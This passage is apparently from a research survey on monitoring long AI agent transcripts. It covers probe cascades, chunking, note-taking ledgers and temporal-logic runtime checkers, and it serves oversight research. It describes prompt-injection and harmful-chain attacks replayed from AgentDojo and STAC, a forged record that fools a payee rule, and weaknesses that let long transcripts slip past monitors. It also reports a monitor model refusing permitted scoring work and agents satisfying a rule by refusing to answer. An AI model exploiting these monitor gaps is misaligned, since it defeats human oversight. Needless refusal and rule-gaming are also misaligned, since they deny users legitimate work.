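A cascade lets a developer accept more false alarms from the probe by having a language model check them. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe clears everything below a lower threshold, flags everything above an upper one and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, and even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash. The error bars are wide, though. McKenzie and colleagues send the cases nearest the median score to the language model and average its score with the probe's. They also found that the combination beat the probe or the language model alone.

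Anthropic and Google DeepMind use probe-first cascades, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, and OpenAI's internal monitoring also starts with probes.

A cascade still depends on the probe's pooling rule because the language model never checks transcripts the probe clears. Suppose a million-token transcript contains one harmful token, token scores are independent and normal, and the probe sends 10% of harmless transcripts to the language model instead of 1%. With maximum pooling, the threshold falls from 5.6 to 5.2 standard deviations above the harmless mean. If the harmful token's score averages 6 on that scale, the chance that its transcript is sent rises from about 66% to 81%. With mean pooling, even if the harmful token's score averages 50, its transcript is sent only 11% of the time, compared with 10% for a harmless one.

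The language model in the second stage has to handle long inputs too. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks, but the cheaper Flash Lite missed 55.4%, far more than the best probes. A pooling rule that ends in a maximum can make this stage easier because it also gives the position of the highest score, so the language model can start with that passage instead of the whole transcript.

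## Splitting transcripts, keeping running state and checking rules explicitly

A monitor has alternatives to reading a long transcript in one pass. It can judge short chunks separately, read in order while updating a small set of notes, or label each step as an event and let an ordinary program apply written rules to the events. The since property shows how each design can lose information that the others keep.

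Suppose a session has twelve events and a monitor splits it into three chunks of four. The checker in the last column is the three-state automaton for the since property:

| Chunk | Events | Seen in the chunk alone | Notes carried forward | Checker's state after each event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan, read secret, approval, edit | A reading, then an approval | Nothing exposed | Clear, exposed, clear, clear |
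| 2 | Run tests, read secret, edit, run tests | A reading, no upload | A secret read since the last approval | Clear, exposed, exposed, exposed |
| 3 | Edit, upload, run tests, finish | An upload, no reading | Upload while exposed | Exposed, alarm, alarm, alarm |

The property is true of this session because the agent read a secret at event 6 and uploaded at event 10, and the only approval came at event 3.

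### What independent chunks lose

A monitor that flags a session whenever any chunk scores above a threshold can't catch this session without false positives. It has to flag chunk 2 or chunk 3, but flagging chunk 2 means also flagging sessions where the agent reads a secret and never uploads anything, and flagging chunk 3 means also flagging ordinary uploads. Adding the chunk scores avoids that problem but ignores their order. If chunk 3 came first, the sum would be the same, even though the upload would come before both readings and the property would be false.

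Splitting a transcript into chunks still allows a check for whether an event occurred, such as a command disabling a firewall, because the whole command lies inside at least one chunk if neighboring chunks overlap slightly. It also allows a check for whether most calls failed if each chunk returns its number of calls and failures, since the totals don't depend on order.

Splitting a transcript into chunks also makes single steps easier to recognise. Martin and Roger's monitors could identify a planted command when the transcript stopped right after it, and a command in a chunk of 20,000 tokens is surrounded by far less text than one in a transcript of 500,000. But taking the maximum score across chunks raises the false alarm rate, because a false alarm on any chunk flags the whole session. With 25 chunks and an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each, a monitor flags 22% of harmless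 sessions.

Overlapping chunks recover relations between events only when the events are closer together than the overlap. Reading every pair of chunks together recovers order and matching at any distance, but the monitor has to read much more. A transcript of 500,000 tokens split into ten chunks of 50,000 has 45 pairs, which total 4.5 million tokens. Reading every pair still doesn't recover the since property, because the approval may be in a third chunk.

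A less demanding fix is to change what the chunk reader returns. For the since property, it can return the state the session would be in after the chunk if it started clear, and the state if it started exposed. Chunk 1 ends clear either way and chunk 2 ends exposed either way. Chunk 3 ends clear if it started clear and in the alarm state if it started exposed. Chaining these results from a clear start gives clear, exposed, alarm. The monitor can still read all chunks in parallel, but the number of results needed for each chunk grows with the number of states, so this suits only rules with few states.

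### How much a running state has to hold

A monitor that reads in order and keeps notes of limited size is a finite-state machine. With b bits of notes, it has at most 2ᵇ states. If two histories leave the same notes, the monitor treats them identically from then on.

The running state for the since property fits in two bits. Tracking needs only five states when five accounts trade the deployment role, though it may be impossible for a transformer that reads the whole transcript in one pass and answers immediately. Majority requires storing twice the number of failures minus the number of calls. In a session of 1,438 calls, that number has at most 2,877 possible values, so it fits in 12 bits.

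Matching can need far more running state, because recording which of m possible tickets have been issued takes m bits. This limit applies to notes just as it did to C-RASP programs. A summary of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 8,300 bits, so it can't record an arbitrary subset of 10,000 tickets.

A model that updates the notes will also make mistakes. If each update is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, all 1,438 are right only 24% of the time. Such mistakes affect the since property less than they affect tracking, because every new reading or approval resets the state, which removes any earlier error about whether a secret is exposed.

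### Suspicion scores and the two-stage ledger

*Paranoid Monitors* tests a form of note-taking on a simulated banking task, where an agent reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. The experimenters inserted harmless email and file searches into recorded sessions and sorted the results into six length bands, the longest above 50,000 tokens. At the beginning, middle or end, they planted one of four violations:

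- The agent pays an address that differs by one letter from the one the user gave.
- The user names a role, a file shows who holds it, and the agent pays someone else.
- The agent splits a forbidden transfer into several smaller ones.
- The agent pays from a budget category that the user had ruled out.

Each harmful session had a nearly identical harmless counterpart, and there were 20 sessions for every combination of length and position. A baseline monitor read each session in full and scored it for suspicion from 1 to 5. The main measure was the suspicion gap, the mean score of harmful sessions minus that of harmless ones.

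With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap fell to about zero in the longest sessions. Beyond 30,000 tokens it could turn negative, the reversal mentioned earlier. The gap fell most sharply for the mistyped address and the split transfer. For the other two violations it was small at every length, so length can't be the main reason the monitor missed them.

The proposed fix uses two model calls. One model reads the full session with a neutral instruction to extract facts into a ledger, and another sees only the ledger and gives the score. This kept the gap above 1.5 for most violations in sessions over 50,000 tokens. All seven Claude models tested got better at detecting the ruled-out budget category, but the weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations.

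Using a ledger also avoided refusals. Haiku 4.5 refused to rate split transfers in every session up to 40,000 tokens and in at least 80% of longer ones, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering, but it did not refuse to extract the ledger. However, a neutral ledger sometimes made the pattern look so ordinary that the second model gave it a low score.

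The comparison is biased toward the ledger, though, because its extraction prompts were written for each kind of violation, while the baseline had one general prompt. That prompt includes the sentence "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious", under which some of the planted payments arguably don't count as suspicious. A better baseline would give a model the whole session and the same specific rules. The extracting model also still has to read the entire transcript, so the ledger shortens only the input to the final judgement.

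### A live trace model

Ordinary code can keep the notes instead. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a program that reads an agent's log once as it grows and updates a record of tools, files, turns, errors and running totals. The program uses this record to print a short page for a human observer and another for the agent.

The researchers tested the observer's page on 12 of their own sessions. They had Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answer six kinds of question, such as which files the agent had touched and which calls had not yet returned a result. With the page, Sonnet 5's accuracy was 0.87 and Haiku 4.5's was 0.85. Sonnet 5's accuracy was 0.48 when it read the raw log instead.

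That difference is weaker evidence about long-context reading than it seems, because the raw reader got only the last 100,000 characters, about 58,000 tokens, while the median log was around 6 million tokens long. It scored 0.83 on the user's latest request, which tends to be near the end, and 0.13 on the list of files. A condensed log of the whole run, cut to the same reading limit, raised Sonnet 5's overall accuracy to about 0.62. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also designed the questions together with the page, which displays the answers by name, and they acknowledge that a simple program could have answered nearly all of them without a language model. None of the questions asked whether the agent had misbehaved. The finding that does carry over to oversight is that code can keep a few chosen facts across a log of any length with very little computation.

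Their experiment with agents shows why the choice of facts matters. An agent followed a chain of 120 files, each containing a number and the name of the next file, and had to report the sum:

| What the agent had | Plain sum, 120 files | Alternating signs, 120 files |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 8 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| The program's page with a running total, plus recent steps | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
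| Full history and its own running notes | 30 of 30 | 9 of 10 |

With alternating signs, the answer depends on the order of the files, so a plain running total is useless. An agent that wrote its own notes could adapt them to the new task. A monitor that records how many readings and approvals occurred, but not which came last, would fail on the since property, which also depends on order.

An early version of the page also caused a subtler error in five of 30 runs. The page showed the correct total, but the agent then added a number that the total already included, because the page and the recent raw steps overlapped. Pakhomov and Nijkamp added a line stating which file the total ran up to, and all five runs succeeded. Monitors that combine running notes with overlapping chunks would need a similar marker.

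### Compiling rules into checkers

An exact checker translates a rule written as a formula into an automaton and advances it one step per event. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses such checkers to block tool calls and to score finished records. The computation needed for each event depends on the rules but not on the length of the record so far. Adding counters lets the rules cover totals such as the number of calls or tokens.

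With variables, one rule can cover every secret, payee or ticket separately. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, add variables to LTL that range over values found in the trace, such as file names and tool arguments. Matching then becomes a short rule, and the checker stores as many identifiers as the session produces. A typical rule without variables is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathrm{search} \to \mathbf{F}\,\mathrm{cite}),$$

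where **G** means "at every step" and **F** means "now or at some later step". It requires every search to be followed at some point by a citation. A checker can evaluate this on a finished record, but it could never use it to block an action, because the citation might always be the next thing the agent does.

### Which rules a checker can decide early

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this distinction precise for executions that may run forever. Every execution that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "No upload while a secret is exposed" is a safety property, and event 10 of the invented session violates it irreparably. The rule about searches and citations is a liveness property, which means that every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it.

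Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let S be the set of executions whose every finite beginning could still be continued into P, and let L contain P and everything outside S. The executions in both S and L are exactly those in P. S is a safety property. Every finite beginning either has a continuation in P or has only continuations outside S, so it can always be continued into L, which makes L a liveness property. For example, "the agent runs the tests, and edits nothing before then" combines a ban on early edits with a requirement that the tests eventually run. Alpern and Schneider's *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* also characterises both classes by the structure of Büchi automata, which are finite automata that read infinite sequences.

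Online checkers therefore need a third verdict. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart define the verdict on a finite beginning of a run as true if every continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. They turn any LTL formula into the smallest deterministic machine that gives these verdicts as early as possible. On a standard collection of practical specifications, almost all the machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

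Some rules stay inconclusive no matter how long a session runs. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks called a property monitorable after a given beginning if a checker could still reach a definite verdict. The search-and-citation rule is never monitorable in this sense. The rule "the agent never disables a firewall, and it eventually runs the tests" is monitorable because disabling a firewall would violate it, even though the rule is not a safety property. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* notes that a rule of the same form, "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition but not under several others. The difference matters in practice because a checker for the firewall rule can report a disabled firewall but can't detect before the session ends that the tests will never run.

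An agent's session eventually ends, and a checker can then decide every rule. Elkoussy and Perez block a call only if it definitely breaks a rule, and leave any undecided rules to a final check. That may be too late for a rule such as "the agent must re-enable any firewall it disables". Adding a deadline of 20 steps turns this rule into a safety property, which a checker can enforce while the session is running.

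### Checkers on simulated agents

Elkoussy and Perez tested online checking on seven language models following synthetic procedures. Their checker blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. The average compliance score, a weighted share of the rules satisfied, rose for five of the models and fell slightly for the other two, which had started among the best. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved most, from 0.60 to 0.87. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, left three models with lower scores than they had without a checker. The tools had names such as "tool_a" and did fixed arithmetic, so the meaning of each call was unambiguous.

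Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, start from a manual written for people. Several instances of a language model translate it into LTL rules and constraints on tool arguments, then test the translation on example traces. During a session, a separate language model labels the task description and free-text tool outputs, while code decides whether each proposed call is allowed and suggests one that would make progress. They report the percentage of tasks on which all five of five runs succeeded. For GPT-5.4 mini, the checker raised it in all four sets of tasks:

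| Tasks | Without the checker | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% |

The checker may not have caused the remaining failures, since an agent can ignore its suggestions. But results also depended on the models used with it. Compliance dropped when weaker models translated the manual, and open-weight models performed poorly as labellers, though one improved after Anand and colleagues fine-tuned it.

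Xiao and colleagues report a larger effect on customer-service tasks with explicit procedures. With their rules, the agent correctly declined 98% of forbidden requests, up from 32%, and completed 90% of permitted ones, compared with 91% without supervision. A second language model that judged each call also got the agent to decline 98% of forbidden requests, but it blocked so many calls that the agent completed only 24% of permitted requests.

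### Replaying recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested formal checking on records that other researchers had collected for different purposes. They replayed attacks from AgentDojo, which contains prompt injections, and STAC, which contains chains of individually harmless calls that end in harm, without running any agent. They used five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one class of risky action: deleting, switching off protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration.

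They also tested narrower rules. One flags a payment only if the payee never appeared in earlier account data, and another flags an email only if the recipient never appeared in the user's contacts or similar records.

| Records | Rule | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | All five general rules | 71.8% | No harmless runs in the set |
| AgentDojo | All five general rules | 70.1% | 29.3% |
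| AgentDojo, banking | Payment needs approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| AgentDojo, banking | Payee must be known | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| AgentDojo, office work | Sending data out needs approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| AgentDojo, office work | Recipient must be known | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The AgentDojo figures are for runs by GPT-4o. The false-alarm rates are rough because they come from only 123 harmless runs, 25 of them in banking. Still, a false-alarm rate near 29% is too high for automatic blocking. If one run in 100 were a successful attack, only about 2% of the alarms from the general rules would be real.

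The checking was reliable, since four implementations flagged the same 347 of the 483 STAC chains. The weakness was in the AgentDojo records, where the user sends one message and then leaves the agent to work alone. No run contains an approval, so "flag risky actions without approval" reduces to "flag risky actions", and a list of keywords would have done as well. By contrast, 52.5% of the records in τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations, contain explicit permission from the user before the agent changes anything.

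The general rules would also miss the violation in the invented session, because they require an approval at any point before the upload, and there was one at event 3. Only a rule with "since" accounts for the second secret. The checker correctly applies whichever formula it is given, so someone has to notice that the two differ.

Narrower rules make better use of history, but an attacker can forge the records they rely on. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line formatted like an account record, 94% of the flagged banking payments passed as payments to a known payee. They then changed the rule to trust only values returned by a lookup the agent had made. This stopped the forgery, and the rule flagged the same attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get around the new rule.

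### Whether checkers only move the problem into labels and rules

The main objection to exact checkers is that they need the hard part to be done already. Someone has to determine whether a shell command reads a secret, and making such judgments about free text usually requires another learned classifier. Someone also has to write down what the agent must not do.

Labelling errors compound. Kekatos and colleagues compared their keyword-based labels with hand labels for 54 tool names and found a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.84. If a labeller recognised 84% of readings and 84% of uploads, and its misses were independent, a perfect checker would catch only 71% of the "since" violations that consist of one reading and one upload. When only the labelling scheme changed, the share of AgentDojo attacks flagged ranged from 69% to 80%, and the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 26%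 to 44%.

The choice of rules may matter even more. Kekatos and colleagues applied their general rules to R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records, and flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. They concluded that most of the danger lay in the meaning of the text, which this kind of checking can't detect. Xiao and colleagues also used deterministic rules on R-Judge, but report 87.0% recall and 97.0% precision. They wrote their rules from the benchmark's own list of risks and could match patterns in the agent's text, so the rules may work better on these records than on new ones. Agents can also satisfy a rule in a way its author didn't intend. Elkoussy and Perez required every name in an agent's answer to appear in some tool output, and agents could comply by refusing to answer.

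Even so, moving the difficulty into labelling helps a lot. A labeller usually reads one step and a little context, so the dilution and length-generalisation problems of whole-transcript monitors mostly don't arise. People can check its labels by hand, which is much easier than finding out why a model gave a 500,000-token transcript a suspicion score of 12. A correction to one label or rule also applies at every transcript length.

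This advantage is weaker when the meaning of a step depends on a distant part of the transcript. Running a script at step 900 may upload a file because of a line the agent wrote at step 30. A labeller given only the command can't detect the upload. Logging the script's effects, such as which files it opened and which addresses it contacted, would help more than interpreting the command better.

Rules also cover only harm that someone anticipated and that the tools can reveal. When Xiao and colleagues replayed prompt injections, 82% of the attacks their rules missed involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent, and others acted through its written reply.

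The final table gives the simplest design that decides each example property, assuming correct event labels. The last column shows whether a verdict of "true" can become final before the session ends. It can't for majority and tracking, because later calls or swaps can always reverse it.

| Property | Simplest design | What it carries forward | Can "true" become final early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Independent chunks, flagged if any chunk is | Nothing | Yes |
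| Order | Running state | Whether the agent has read a secret | Yes |
| Since | Running state | Whether an approval has come since the last reading | Yes |
| Majority | Independent chunks with added counts | Numbers of calls and failures | No |
| Matching | Exact checker with a table of identifiers | Every identifier issued so far | Yes |
| Tracking | Running state | The current holder of the role | No |
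| Reachability | Exact checker that marks files, or graph search for a codebase | Every file that secret data has reached, or all the links | Yes |
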